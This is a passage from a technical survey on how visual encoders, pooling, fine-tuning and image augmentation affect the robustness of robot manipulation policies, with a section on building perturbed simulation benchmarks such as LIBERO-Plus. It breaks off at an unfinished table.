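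ImageNet accuracy was a weak predictor of success in this study too, with rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.38. It has now been unreliable in three studies, so a high ImageNet score is a poor reason to choose an encoder for a robot.

The inverse-dynamics test is the only one of these that used encoders left out of the fit, and it covered success without visual shifts. The Jaccard index, attention mass and attention entropy have not yet been shown to predict success under visual shifts for encoders left out of the fit.

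### How far the features move

Another approach is to measure how much a visual change alters the encoder's features. Hwang and colleagues take the first camera image of $J = 20$ episodes in the training set-up and again in the changed set-up, with the same task and starting positions. They average the patch tokens of each image into one vector $f$ and compute the mean cosine distance between the pairs:

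$$d = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(1 - \cos\big(f(x_j^{\text{new}}),\, f(x_j^{\text{train}})\big)\Big) .$$

A distance of zero means the two vectors always point in the same direction. The distance was computed for 31 to 63 set-ups per policy, with different grippers, arms and camera positions, and compared with the change in success. A useful measure should give a strongly negative correlation.

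| Policy | Set-ups | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 63 | −0.76 | −0.85 to −0.62 |
| τ0-VLA | 49 | −0.61 | −0.76 to −0.40 |
| π0.5 | 54 | −0.55 | −0.72 to −0.33 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 49 | −0.54 | −0.74 to −0.28 |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.02 | −0.38 to 0.44 |

The intervals are narrower than those for the attention measures because there are many more points. But each point is a set-up for one policy, so the results show which changes are likely to harm a given policy, not which encoder is more robust. Comparing cosine distances across encoders would be risky because one network's features may all point in similar directions while another's are widely spread, and the same distance could then affect the policy very differently.

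The useful signal came from the wrist camera. With the external camera alone, the correlation fell to −0.38 for X-VLA and to near zero for π0.5, GR00T and τ0-VLA. OpenVLA has only an external camera, which may be why the method failed on that model.

Even for the other policies, the distance worked better for ranking than for a yes-or-no warning. Hwang and colleagues chose a threshold using all set-ups but one, then used it to predict whether the remaining set-up would cause a significant drop. This was more accurate than always giving the more common answer only for X-VLA (87% against 79%). For π0.5, it was right 76% of the time, while always predicting a drop would have been right 91% of the time.

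The distance also can't detect failures that have no visible cause in the first image. When the simulated gripper had new physical properties but looked the same, GR00T's features moved less than they did after a change of arm. Yet the policy mostly failed with the altered gripper and kept most of its successes with the new arm.

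## How pooling, fine-tuning and augmentation change robustness

A policy's robustness depends on more than its encoder's weights. Tsagkas and colleagues tested two policies that used the same robot arm, the same frozen DINOv3 encoder and the same demonstrations. The policies differed only in the pooling step, which condenses the patch tokens into the policy's input, but among unfamiliar objects one scored 17.5% and the other 75%. Fine-tuning the encoder or altering the training images can matter as much.

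### Four ways to pool the features

Suppose the encoder outputs $N$ patch tokens $F_1, \dots, F_N$. The simplest pooling step keeps only the class token or averages the patch tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i .$$

The mug from the earlier example covers 9 of 196 patches, so it makes up 4.6% of this average. The class token weights patches unevenly, but its weights come from pretraining and don't depend on the robot's task.

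Spatial softmax gives the policy the location of each feature instead of its strength. For feature channel $d$ and a patch at image position $(x_i, y_i)$, with coordinates from −1 to 1, it computes

$$s_i^{(d)} = \frac{\exp(F_{i,d})}{\sum_j \exp(F_{j,d})}, \qquad \hat{x}^{(d)} = \sum_i s_i^{(d)} x_i, \qquad \hat{y}^{(d)} = \sum_i s_i^{(d)} y_i .$$

This works well if a channel responds to only one object. If the channel responds equally to the mug at $x = -0.5$ and a new can at $x = 0.8$, the result is their average, $x = 0.15$, where there is neither a mug nor a can.

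TokenLearner produces a few summary tokens. A small convolutional network $\phi_m$ gives each patch a weight, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ limits to between 0 and 1:

$$A^{(m)} = \sigma\big(\phi_m(F)\big), \qquad T^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i^{(m)} F_i .$$

Attentive Feature Aggregation (AFA), the method that Tsagkas and colleagues propose, learns a vector $q$, called the query, and compares it with every patch:

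$$a_i = \frac{\exp\big(q\cdot(F_i W_K)/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(q\cdot(F_j W_K)/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i\, F_i W_V .$$

Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. For a vision transformer, AFA uses 12 attention heads, each with 64 of the 768 feature dimensions. The behaviour-cloning loss trains the query, both matrices and the policy, while the encoder stays frozen.

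If the nine mug patches score 4 in this comparison and all other patches score 0, the mug's weight rises from 4.6% to 72%. But a new tablecloth can still change the weights. If its 118 patches match the query enough to score 2 instead of 0, the mug's weight falls to 34%. AFA also can't remove information about the tablecloth that self-attention has already mixed into the mug's own tokens.

### What a trained query gains

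Tsagkas and colleagues tested all four pooling methods in their Meta-World comparison of 14 frozen encoders. Under training conditions, AFA raised the average success rate only slightly, from 63.1% with ordinary pooling to 66.4%. Most of its benefit appeared only under new lighting or table textures, where it was the best method for 11 of the 14 encoders and tripled the success rate for several of them.

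Encoders pretrained on images with hidden patches gained the most. For CLIP and the supervised transformer, no other method beat the class token, which Tsagkas and colleagues attribute to pretraining objectives that train one output for the whole image rather than individual patch tokens. The third exception was R3M, for which TokenLearner did slightly better.

Success under training conditions can be a misleading guide to robustness. Spatial softmax did slightly better than AFA under training conditions, but under shift it did worse than ordinary pooling for all but three encoders. TokenLearner did poorly in both settings. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that its averaging discards location and that its weights become unstable in unfamiliar images. These explanations are incomplete, because AFA also sums weighted patches and computes its weights from the image. The number of sets of weights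 may also matter. AFA uses 12, whereas TokenLearner used only one in an earlier version of the study, *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025).

AFA's extra weights do not explain its gain. In the earlier version, the team deepened the ordinary policy network until it had as many weights as the policy with AFA, but the deeper network still did worse. The gain varied by task. AFA helped little with opening a drawer, probably because the drawer is large and the gripper's fingers never have to move.

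For the test on a real arm, the team recorded 60 demonstrations of putting a small blue box into a tin, then placed up to seven everyday objects around it. A second robot pushed an object across a table, and the team tested its robustness by adding objects or changing the light.

| Task | Condition | Ordinary pooling (%) | AFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box into tin | Training conditions | 87.5 | 85.0 |
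| Box into tin | Added objects | 17.5 | 75.0 |
| Pushing | Training conditions | 80 | 80 |
| Pushing | Added objects or changed light | 0 | 100 |

Each box result comes from 20 attempts, with half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it. Seven pick-ups with no placements would therefore score 17.5%, so that figure is not a plain success rate. The pushing test was smaller, with 10 attempts under training conditions and 16 under shift in total. Chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but neither test measures how much the result would vary with a new training seed. The team did not move the camera in any of these experiments, so it is unknown whether AFA helps with a new viewpoint.

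### Keeping every patch token

A policy can also skip pooling and read all the patch tokens. The policy in Liang and colleagues' comparison does this in eight of its layers, using the same kind of cross-attention as AFA but with 32 learned queries and 16 action tokens. When they replaced each camera's patch tokens with their average and retrained the policy, success in the simulated kitchen fell from 32.3% to 9.9% with DINOv2 and from 31.2% to 6.4% with DINOv3.

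In Meta-World, ordinary pooling scored only 3 points below AFA under training conditions, but this result is not directly comparable with the kitchen result. For transformers such as DINOv2, ordinary pooling in Meta-World meant keeping the class token, not averaging the patches. The Meta-World policies also received proprioception, whereas the kitchen policies had to locate the robot's hands from the image alone. The kitchen result is strong evidence against averaging, but it measures success under ordinary conditions, so it does not show how either policy would handle an unfamiliar change.

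### Frozen, partly adapted and fully fine-tuned encoders

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the encoder. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes far less. It keeps each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a small trainable correction,

$$W' = W + BA ,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 768 by 768 matrix and $r = 16$, training updates 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Adapters are another partial method, in which small trainable layers sit between the frozen ones.

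Fine-tuning the encoder usually raises success under training conditions. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, freezing the DINOv2 encoder lowered average success on LIBERO from 97.0% to 77.2%. The same network with random initial weights, trained together with the policy, reached 78.1%. Pretraining therefore added about 19 points, but only with fine-tuning.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on two benchmarks, which improved all ten results, but by widely varying amounts. On RoboTwin, VGGT-Ω rose from 50.0% to 76.1%, while DINOv2 rose only from 49.4% to 51.6%. In the kitchen tasks, DINOv3 scored below DINOv2 and VC-1 when frozen but above both after fine-tuning. A ranking of frozen encoders may therefore not apply to policies that fine-tune them.

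Small encoder updates seem safer than large ones when data are scarce. Liang and colleagues trained the encoder at a tenth of the policy's learning rate. In *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robot hand brought an object within 1.5 cm of its target pose more often after small encoder updates, but less often after larger ones.

A fine-tuned encoder may overfit to the one setting in the demonstrations and so do worse when the camera pose, lighting or texture changes. Tsagkas and colleagues kept the encoder frozen partly for this reason, but they did not compare it with a fine-tuned one.

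More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much of the encoder they fine-tuned. Under the most extreme visual changes, partial fine-tuning could keep the highest average performance. This suggests that fine-tuning part of the encoder may work better than freezing it or retraining all of it.

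The closest test with behaviour cloning is by Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *LA-JEPA*. They trained a small policy on features from V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder that learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a clip. Their full training recipe adapts the encoder with LoRA. When they froze it instead and kept everything else the same, success changed as follows:

| Test | With LoRA (%) | Frozen (%) |
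|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, original scenes | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| LIBERO-Plus, perturbed scenes | 79.5 | 74.8 |
| RoboTwin, original scenes | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 33.1 | 32.1 |

The partly adapted encoder was at least as robust as the frozen one. But every policy in this table also trained on altered images, which may have kept the encoder from specialising in one appearance. The comparison does not include full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether that would have been less robust. Tsagkas and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which adapters improved generalisation, but the training data in that study covered diverse objects.

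### Encoders trained from scratch

In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022), Hansen and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch with data augmentation was competitive with frozen pretrained encoders. A frozen DINOv2 and a randomly initialised network also score nearly the same on LIBERO, which suggests that training from scratch can still match a frozen encoder when test conditions match those in training.

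Policies that succeed equally often in familiar scenes can differ in robustness. Jones and colleagues found that, under severe visual changes, pretrained encoders did much better than one trained from scratch. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, which also uses reinforcement learning, reports more mixed results. An agent trained from scratch succeeded in 52% of attempts at the first level of changed appearance and 29% at the second. With frozen DINOv2 features, the same learning method reached 72% and 65%. But with frozen MAE features, it reached at most 35% at the first level, worse than training from scratch.

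Augmentation did not close this gap. It raised the from-scratch agent's success at the second level from 29% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier advantage had shrunk by the time both agents finished training.

### Altering the training images

Image augmentation changes a training image but keeps the recorded action, so the policy learns to act the same way despite the change. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) states that a policy should ignore changes that leave the required movement the same and respond to those that alter it. Tilting the external camera's image slightly is therefore safe, because the robot's correct movement does not depend on where that camera points. But turning a red block blue is unsafe if the instruction is to pick up the red one.

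Clémente and colleagues leave 30% of the training examples unaltered. The others can receive any combination of three changes:

- changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and gamma, with hue shifted by at most 11° on the colour circle;
- blur or fog in the external camera's image;
- a simulated rotation of the external camera, by up to 4° sideways or up and down and 3° about its optical axis.

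The rotation moves each pixel $\mathbf{p}$ to $K R K^{-1}\mathbf{p}$, where $K$ contains the camera's intrinsics and $R$ is the rotation matrix. Except at the border, the result matches the image from a camera that has physically turned. In a 256-pixel LIBERO image, a 4° turn moves the centre by about 22 pixels.

Removing augmentation from the full recipe lowered scores by 2.4 points in the original scenes of both benchmarks, but by 13 points on LIBERO-Plus and 15 in RoboTwin's randomised scenes. Augmentation was the most important training addition for robustness. It also takes more computation, because a frozen encoder has to process new images at every training step instead of processing every recording once and storing the features.

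The choice of encoder still mattered. Clémente and colleagues also trained policies on features from the video compressor of Wan2.2, a video-generation model that uses these features to reconstruct pixels. The table shows success with and without the recipe's robustness additions (augmentation, LoRA and randomly withheld inputs).

| Features | Additions | LIBERO-Plus (%) | RoboTwin, randomised (%) |
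|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Yes | 79.5 | 33.1 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | No | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Wan2.2 compressor | Yes | 68.9 | 4.7 |
| Wan2.2 compressor | No | 36.1 | 0.7 |

On LIBERO-Plus, the same additions added 12 points with V-JEPA features and 33 with the compressor's. On RoboTwin, they added 15 points with V-JEPA features and only 4 with the compressor's. The effect of an encoder or training recipe on robustness therefore can't be measured once and assumed to hold for any policy. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are much larger than the variation of 0.4 and 2.2 points that the team measured across three seeds of the full recipe.

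These LIBERO-Plus scores measure more than visual robustness. Clémente and colleagues found that the benchmark's released software adds the perturbation's settings to the written instruction in 8,493 of its 10,030 test cases, so most policies face garbled text as well as a changed scene. Correcting the text raised the small policy's three-seed average from 80.0% to 86.3% and raised the score of another policy, Fast-WAM, by 19 points.

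### Withholding a whole camera

Camera dropout removes one camera's image from some training examples, so that the policy can't rely on always having it. Clémente and colleagues withheld each eligible camera with a probability of 10% but always kept at least one. They tested five versions of the policy on the camera and sensor-noise perturbations of LIBERO-Plus:

| Encoder | Augmentation | Camera that training may withhold | Moved camera (%) | Sensor noise (%) |
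|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, stored features | No | Wrist only | 11.4 | 42.0 |
| Frozen, stored features | No | Either | 43.8 | 67.1 |
| LoRA | No | Either | 43.9 | 73.3 |
| Frozen, run during training | Yes | Either | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| LoRA | Yes | Either | 72.5 | 83.6 |

Withholding either camera's image in training, instead of only the wrist image, nearly quadrupled success with a moved camera, but from an unusually low baseline of 11.4%. Withholding only the wrist image trains the policy to work from the external camera alone, which is the camera that LIBERO-Plus moves, so the policy might have done better with no dropout at all. The change also nearly doubled the average number of missing images, from 0.10 to 0.19 per example, so more dropout may explain part of the gain.

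In the full recipe, camera dropout raised the score by only 4 points across all LIBERO-Plus perturbations. In RoboTwin's randomised scenes, the policy scored 2.8 points higher without it, although this difference could be due to the training seed.

The further rise from 43.8% to 74.6% came with augmentation, but the augmented policy also trained for 120,000 steps instead of 90,000, and its encoder ran during training. These last two changes probably contributed little, because the LoRA version shared both and scored 43.9%. Augmentation is the likely cause, but the table does not show which part of it helped. Blur and fog may have prepared the policy for sensor noise. The simulated rotations resemble some of the camera turns in the test, so the 74.6% does not show that the policy can handle camera movements unlike those it trained on. Ray maps or synthesised views, discussed earlier, address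 the larger movements that a simple image warp can't imitate.

### Hiding parts of the view

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, hid parts of images instead of whole cameras. For an image $o$, a mask $m$ that is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is hidden, and a replacement pattern $c$, the policy receives

$$\tilde{o} = m \odot o + (1 - m)\odot c ,$$

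where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They left half of the training examples untouched and, in most versions, hid a random share of the image, anywhere from nothing to all of it, in the other half. The policy still had to predict the correct action and the unaltered future video. During testing, nothing was hidden.

The policy was Fast-WAM, a large fine-tuned video-generation model that receives its images through a frozen compressor. It learned 50 simulated two-armed tasks against one fixed background. The team then changed the table and wall textures and ran 30 attempts per task.

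| Hidden during training | Success, original background (%) | Success, new background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 7.6 |
| One rectangle in one view | 78.4 | 27.4 |
| Scattered pixels in one view, one replacement colour | 82.7 | 34.8 |
| Object shapes and patterns in one view | 79.2 | 53.4 |
| The same, with the hidden area spread over three views | 80.9 | 41.2 |
| The same, at full strength in all three views | 80.2 | 58.1 |

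The shape of the hidden regions mattered far more than realistic texture. With a plain colour in place of the object shapes' textures, success with a new background was still 50.6%. Concentrating the hidden area in one view also worked better than spreading the same amount over three.

Covering part of the table with another colour both removes information and changes the table's appearance. One comparison partly separates these effects. Hiding up to a third of the tokens inside the network, without repainting anything, raised success with a new background from 7.6% to 17.0%. Covering the same share of the image with a replacement colour raised it to 20.6%. At this masking strength, most of the gain came from removing information, but the comparison did not include the stronger masks that worked best.

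In a second simulator, where the demonstrations already had varied backgrounds, the best method raised success from 53.9% to 73.3%. This gain of 19 points, compared with 50 in the first simulator, suggests that hidden views partly make up for the lack of variety when the background is fixed.

Ding and colleagues also measured how much a new background changes the policy's actions. They rendered the same 100 simulated states with five textures, keeping the robot and objects in place, and computed the normalised difference between the predicted movements. The difference fell from 0.247 with ordinary training to 0.056 with the best method. Across 13 training methods, its correlation with success on new backgrounds was −0.97. Unlike the attention measures in the previous section, this measure covers the encoder and the policy together. But all 13 policies shared one architecture, so the result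 does not show that the measure can rank different encoders.

The benefit carried over to a real two-armed robot. The team trained one policy on ordinary images and another on images with regions hidden in all three views. Both policies used the same 50 demonstrations per task, across five tasks. Each percentage below comes from 150 attempts.

| Condition | Ordinary training (%) | Hidden regions (%) |
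|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7 | 78.0 |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3 | 65.3 |
| Low light | 10.0 | 72.7 |
| Added objects | 49.3 | 56.0 |
| Average of the four changes | 15.3 | 68.0 |

The gains behind this average differed widely between conditions. With hidden regions, the policy went from almost always failing on a new tabletop to often succeeding. When the team added objects, success rose by only 7 points overall and fell on one of the five tasks. In simulation, however, hidden regions raised success by 44 points in scenes with added clutter, from 18.6% to 62.5%, but by only 12 under new lighting, from 65.9% to 77.5%.

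Ding and colleagues ran each training method only once, so the smaller differences between masks could change with a new seed. The gains of more than 60 points on the real robot are much less likely to disappear. Those gains apply to changes in lighting and surfaces, not viewpoint, because Ding and colleagues did not move the cameras.

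## How to build a perturbed test in simulation

A simulator can replace a tablecloth without moving any object, lamp or camera. If the policy's success rate then falls, the new tablecloth is the likely cause, and researchers can repeat the comparison thousands of times. The result still depends on choices they make before the first rollout, such as how far to move the camera and which variants to leave out.

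### The procedure

1. Fix everything except the encoder: the demonstrations, the policy network, the pooling step, the length of training and the rule for choosing a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training).
2. Choose the factors, and define each one so that it changes a single thing.
3. Give each factor a range in physical units, with several strengths between the training value and the end of the range.
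4. Draw the variants and save them with their scene seeds before testing any policy.
5. Check that each variant really differs from the training scene, that the task is still solvable and that the target is still visible.
6. Run every encoder's policies on the same saved variants, and on the same scenes without the perturbation.
7. Hold back some textures, lights and camera poses, and preferably one whole factor, until all design decisions are final.

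*ViewPACT* (2026) uses the same policy design for every method it compares and selects the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which requires no perturbed rollouts. If a team instead picks the checkpoint that works best under new lighting, the lighting test no longer measures how the policy handles an unfamiliar change.

Defining a factor can also take care. Robots have failed on new kitchen countertops, but a new countertop can differ in height as well as appearance, and either difference could have caused the failure. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) offers a systematic vocabulary for naming what a test changes.

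Testing every encoder on the same saved variants makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise one encoder might get easier object positions than another, and the difference in success would partly reflect luck. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) samples its camera perturbations before evaluation. Policies tested on the same variant start from the same image, although they soon move differently.

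### What existing suites vary

*KitchenShift* (Xing, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early protocol that tests a trained policy in altered versions of its training environment, without further training (a zero-shot test). It has seven factors with fewer than ten settings each. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) expanded the idea with Factor World, which adds 11 factors with over 100 settings each to Meta-World tasks. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) added 14 factors to RLBench, another set of simulated tasks. LIBERO-Plus followed in 2025, and *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) introduced 80 two-armed tasks in four furnished rooms.

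| Suite | Light | Camera | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor World | Ambient and diffuse light from 0.2 to 0.8 | Moved by up to 2.5, 5 or 7.5 cm along each axis, with small rotations | 162 images, plus plain colours |
| COLOSSEUM | Red, green and blue each from 0 to 0.5 | Position offsets up to 0.1, angle offsets up to 0.05 | 213 images and 20 colours |
| LIBERO-Plus | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | Distance 1.01 to 2 times the original; moved 15° to 75° around the scene; turned by 2° to 10° | 950 images |
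| RoboPRO | Colour multiplied by 0.4 to 1.8; shadows on or off | Image shifted by up to 5 pixels, anew in every frame | 1,000 images per type of furniture |

The camera tests differ so much that a policy could pass one and fail another. If COLOSSEUM's offsets are in metres and radians, its cameras move at most 10 cm along each axis and rotate about 3° around it. For a camera 1 m away, the smallest move around the scene in LIBERO-Plus is 26 cm.

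Tsagkas and colleagues give exact ranges for their own lighting test in Meta-World. For each variant, they draw the following values at random:

- diffuse light from 0.3 to 1.0, separately for red, green and blue;
- specular highlights from 0.1 to 0.5;
- the position of each lamp, from −2 to 2 units horizontally and 0.5 to 3 units in height;
- the direction of each lamp, with horizontal components from −1 to 1 and a downward component of up to −1.

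Random draws like these cover a wide range of lighting but include few extreme cases. If the draws are uniform, all three colour channels fall below 0.5 in only about 2% of variants, so the average success rate barely reflects performance in dim rooms. Colour, direction and highlights also change together, so it is hard to trace a failure to any one of them. To study dim light, a tester can fix the other settings and reduce the brightness in steps, for instance to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of its training value.

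A light value of 0.5 has no fixed meaning outside its simulator, so it helps to report the training value and the average pixel brightness before and after the change. Some tests edit the rendered image instead of changing the simulated light. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies* multiplies all pixel values by 0.5, which darkens the image uniformly but adds no new shadows or highlights.

Texture changes have no natural unit of strength. Tsagkas and colleagues tested policies on 30 table textures and saw both successes and failures with familiar-looking textures and with vivid ones, so how a texture looks to a person is a poor measure of how strong the change is. It is safer to treat the textures as a sample from a named collection and report how much success varies among them.

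Factor World also holds back 81 of its 162 texture images and 70 of its 170 distractor objects for testing.

### Checking the variants

A variant that no policy can solve lowers every encoder's score without helping to compare them. Most of the necessary checks don't require a trained policy:

- **Stability.** *RoboLab* simulates each automatically generated scene for 300 steps under gravity and typically rejects it if an object moves more than 2 cm.
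- **Solvability.** New lighting, textures or camera poses don't change the physics, so the recorded actions should still complete the task when a computer replays them from the same starting state. If objects have moved, a scripted controller that reads their positions directly from the simulator can attempt the task instead.
- **Visibility.** The simulator can label every pixel by object, which makes it easy to count the target's pixels in each camera image. Doubling the camera's distance shrinks a mug that covered nine patches to about two. Moving the camera 75° around the scene may put the robot arm in front of it.
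- **Actual change.** One perturbation in LIBERO-PRO moves each task to a living-room table. As *RageVLA* (2026) points out, five of the tasks already take place there and stay unchanged.
- **Unintended change.** LIBERO-Plus's software adds perturbation settings to most written instructions, as Clémente and colleagues found. *MiniWAM* (2026) avoids this by giving the policy the original LIBERO instruction unless the test is meant to change the wording. It also records the exact version of the benchmark's code and assets.

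Researchers should exclude variants for reasons such as a hidden target, not because the policies under test do badly on them. Otherwise the exclusions could favour one of the encoders.

### Which factors are hardest?

Xie and colleagues tested how much each factor contributes to failures in new surroundings, in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, they used three Factor World tasks: placing a block, moving a block between bins and opening a door. They trained policies in 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments, each with its own value for every factor, and used five seeds per task. They then gave one factor 100 new values and computed the generalisation gap, which is success in the training environments minus success with the new values.

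New camera positions and object textures caused some of the largest gaps. New table textures and positions were also hard, while backgrounds, distractors and lighting were easier. The largest gap fell from about 40 points with five training environments to less than 10 points with 100.

The real robot was mobile, with cameras in its head, and had to pick up one of six objects from the top of a cabinet. Its policy had been trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations of 13 skills, all with the same head orientation. Xie and colleagues created new conditions by using coloured LED lights, turning the robot's head, and covering either the cabinet top or the wall behind it with patterned paper. They ran 12 attempts for each new condition.

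| Change | New conditions | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7 |
| Background | 3 | 88.9 |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3 |
| Distractor objects | 3 | 80.6 |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8 |
| Camera orientation | 2 | 45.8 |

Xie and colleagues describe the order of difficulty as consistent between simulation and reality. In both, changes to the camera and table texture were harder than changes to the background, lighting and distractors. Within the easier group, however, new backgrounds did the least harm on the real robot but more harm than lighting and distractors in simulation.

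They attribute this to the many backgrounds already in the robot's training data. The same reasoning applies to the camera, because the data contained only one head orientation. The ranking therefore reflects which factors varied in the training data as well as how hard each factor is in itself.

The table and background tests used the same patterned paper, so the pattern's location must explain most of the difference between their results. This makes the comparison fairer than most comparisons between factors, which lack such a common scale.

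The study also tested two pretrained encoders in simulation, R3M and CLIP. Both worked well in the training environments but did much worse when many of the factors changed. CLIP did better than a network trained from scratch on new object textures and about the same on most other factors. R3M generalised poorly to everything except distractors, which fits its fragility in the later comparisons of frozen encoders.

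Varied training data helped the real robot much more. Only 35% of its demonstrations came from the setting used in the test. The others included opening a fridge and operating a cereal dispenser. A policy trained without them did about as well in the original scene but much worse in the changed ones. A fair comparison of two encoders therefore requires training their policies on the same demonstrations, including those of other tasks.

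### How LIBERO-Plus was made

LIBERO-Plus has become a common test for vision-language-action models. Fei and colleagues started with LIBERO's 40 tasks, which form four suites, and chose seven factors to vary: camera viewpoint, lighting, background texture, sensor noise, object layout, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. They generated 500 variants for each combination of suite and factor, 14,000 in total. They then ran several models on these variants, removed those that all or most models solved, and balanced the rest across 21 narrower types of change, which left 10,030 variants.

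The selection removed 46% of the background variants and 43% of the lighting variants, but only 20% of the camera variants. It therefore changed both the difficulty of each factor and its weight in the total score. Camera, lighting and background together now make up 38% of the variants, so a high total score does not necessarily mean that a policy is robust to these three.

Even though easy variants were removed, the success rate of the policy π0 under changed lighting rose from 79.6% on the original candidates to 85.0% on the final benchmark, probably because balancing changed the mix of lights.

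#### Difficulty levels

Fei and colleagues also gave each variant a difficulty level from 1 to 5, based on how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved it. All four solved the Level 1 variants, and none solved the Level 5 variants.

These levels reflect the weaknesses of four particular models, not the strength of the perturbation. A variant can be at Level 4 because the camera moved a long way or because three of the models cope badly with a small move. UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the camera variants, so almost no camera variant could reach Level 1, however small the move. Level 5 may also mix difficult variants with impossible ones.

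Chance also affects the levels. If each of the four models has a 50% chance of solving a variant, that variant has a 1 in 16 chance of ending up at Level 1 and the same chance of ending up at Level 5.

For the four models used to set the levels, success falls from Level 1 to Level 5 by definition. A new model's curve shows how closely its failures resemble theirs. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) nevertheless presents the levels as increasing severity of each perturbation. The confusion is understandable, because Fei and colleagues describe their own plots as showing increasing intensity and also use the names L1 to L5 for actual strengths of sensor noise, such as motion blur with a radius of 5 at the weakest level and 35 at the strongest.

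#### One attempt per variant

The standard protocol runs each variant once. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) defends this by noting that each of the 40 original tasks has about 250 variants. Each suite therefore has about 2,500 attempts, which gives its success rate a standard error of less than 1 percentage point.

This is a good argument for averages. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, running 1,000 variants once covers many more situations than running 100 variants ten times. Let $V$ be the number of variants, $k$ the number of attempts at each, $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the true success rate between variants and $\sigma_w^2$ the average chance variance within a variant. The variance of the overall average is

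$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Vk} .$$

If both variances are 0.12, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 variants and 3.6 with 100. This formula accounts only for the choice of variants and chance in each attempt, not for differences between training seeds.

A single attempt reveals very little about a variant. *RoboSeed* (2026) acknowledges this limit, and its records contain duplicate results for 101 variants, three of which list both a success and a failure. *WAMotor* (2026) runs three trials instead of one, which is still too few to distinguish a 50% success rate from an 80% one. Finding out why a policy fails under a particular lamp requires many attempts under that lamp.

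Totals can be stable even with only one run of each variant per evaluation. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this way in *DIVA* and averaged 72.6% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points.

To save compute during development, *MiniWAM* uses a fixed subset of 2,000 variants that covers every combination of suite, factor and difficulty level found in the benchmark. A team that makes design decisions with this subset should take its final score from the other 8,030 variants, because the subset is no longer held-out data.

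### Training on the test's perturbations

Fei and colleagues built a training set of over 20,000 recordings that varies six of the same factors as their benchmark, but not the robot's starting pose.

Further training on this set raised OpenVLA-OFT's total score from 67.9% to 79.5% and its success under camera changes to 92.8%. With a changed starting pose, the policy improved only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training mostly fixed failures that the new data covered.

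*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained on both clean and randomised RoboTwin 2.0 scenes scored 88.2% in clean scenes and 88.3% in randomised ones. The gap between the two conditions disappeared when the training data resembled the test data.

Such results show whether a policy can learn to handle a known range of conditions. A zero-shot test measures how well the policy handles conditions that its task demonstrations did not include. For pretrained encoders, the zero-shot test is usually more informative, because varied demonstrations can compensate for an encoder's weakness.

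A ranking that mixes models adapted to the benchmark with models that were not is misleading. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus without any adaptation to it, higher than the 79.5% that OpenVLA-OFT reached with special training. Someone who saw only the two totals would not know that the higher score was achieved under the harder condition, without adaptation.

### Are camera changes harder than lighting changes?

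On LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues found that models were most vulnerable to changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose, and more resilient to changes in lighting. The benchmark's camera variants include moves of 75° around the scene. Camera moves and lighting changes can't be measured on a common scale, so the ranking holds only for the chosen ranges.

Which perturbations harm a policy most depends on the ranges tested. In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues tested three fine-tuned policies with new lighting, slight blur and shifted images. Success rose by 3 to 4 points on average, whereas reworded instructions lowered it by 6 to 8. They conclude that current policies generalise to unseen visual perturbations, but their visual changes were mild. Images shifted by at most 5 pixels, and the shift changed in every frame, so its effect could partly average out over an attempt.

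The rise in success probably doesn't mean the changes helped. Li and colleagues attribute it partly to chance, and they used only 12 of the 80 tasks in this test. If they ran 40 attempts per task, as in their main protocol, the difference between two success rates near 65% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The ranking can also depend on the policy. *RoboLab* varied lighting and camera pose for policies trained on real recordings, in two simple simulated tasks:

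| Change | π0.5 (%) | π0-FAST (%) | π0 (%) |
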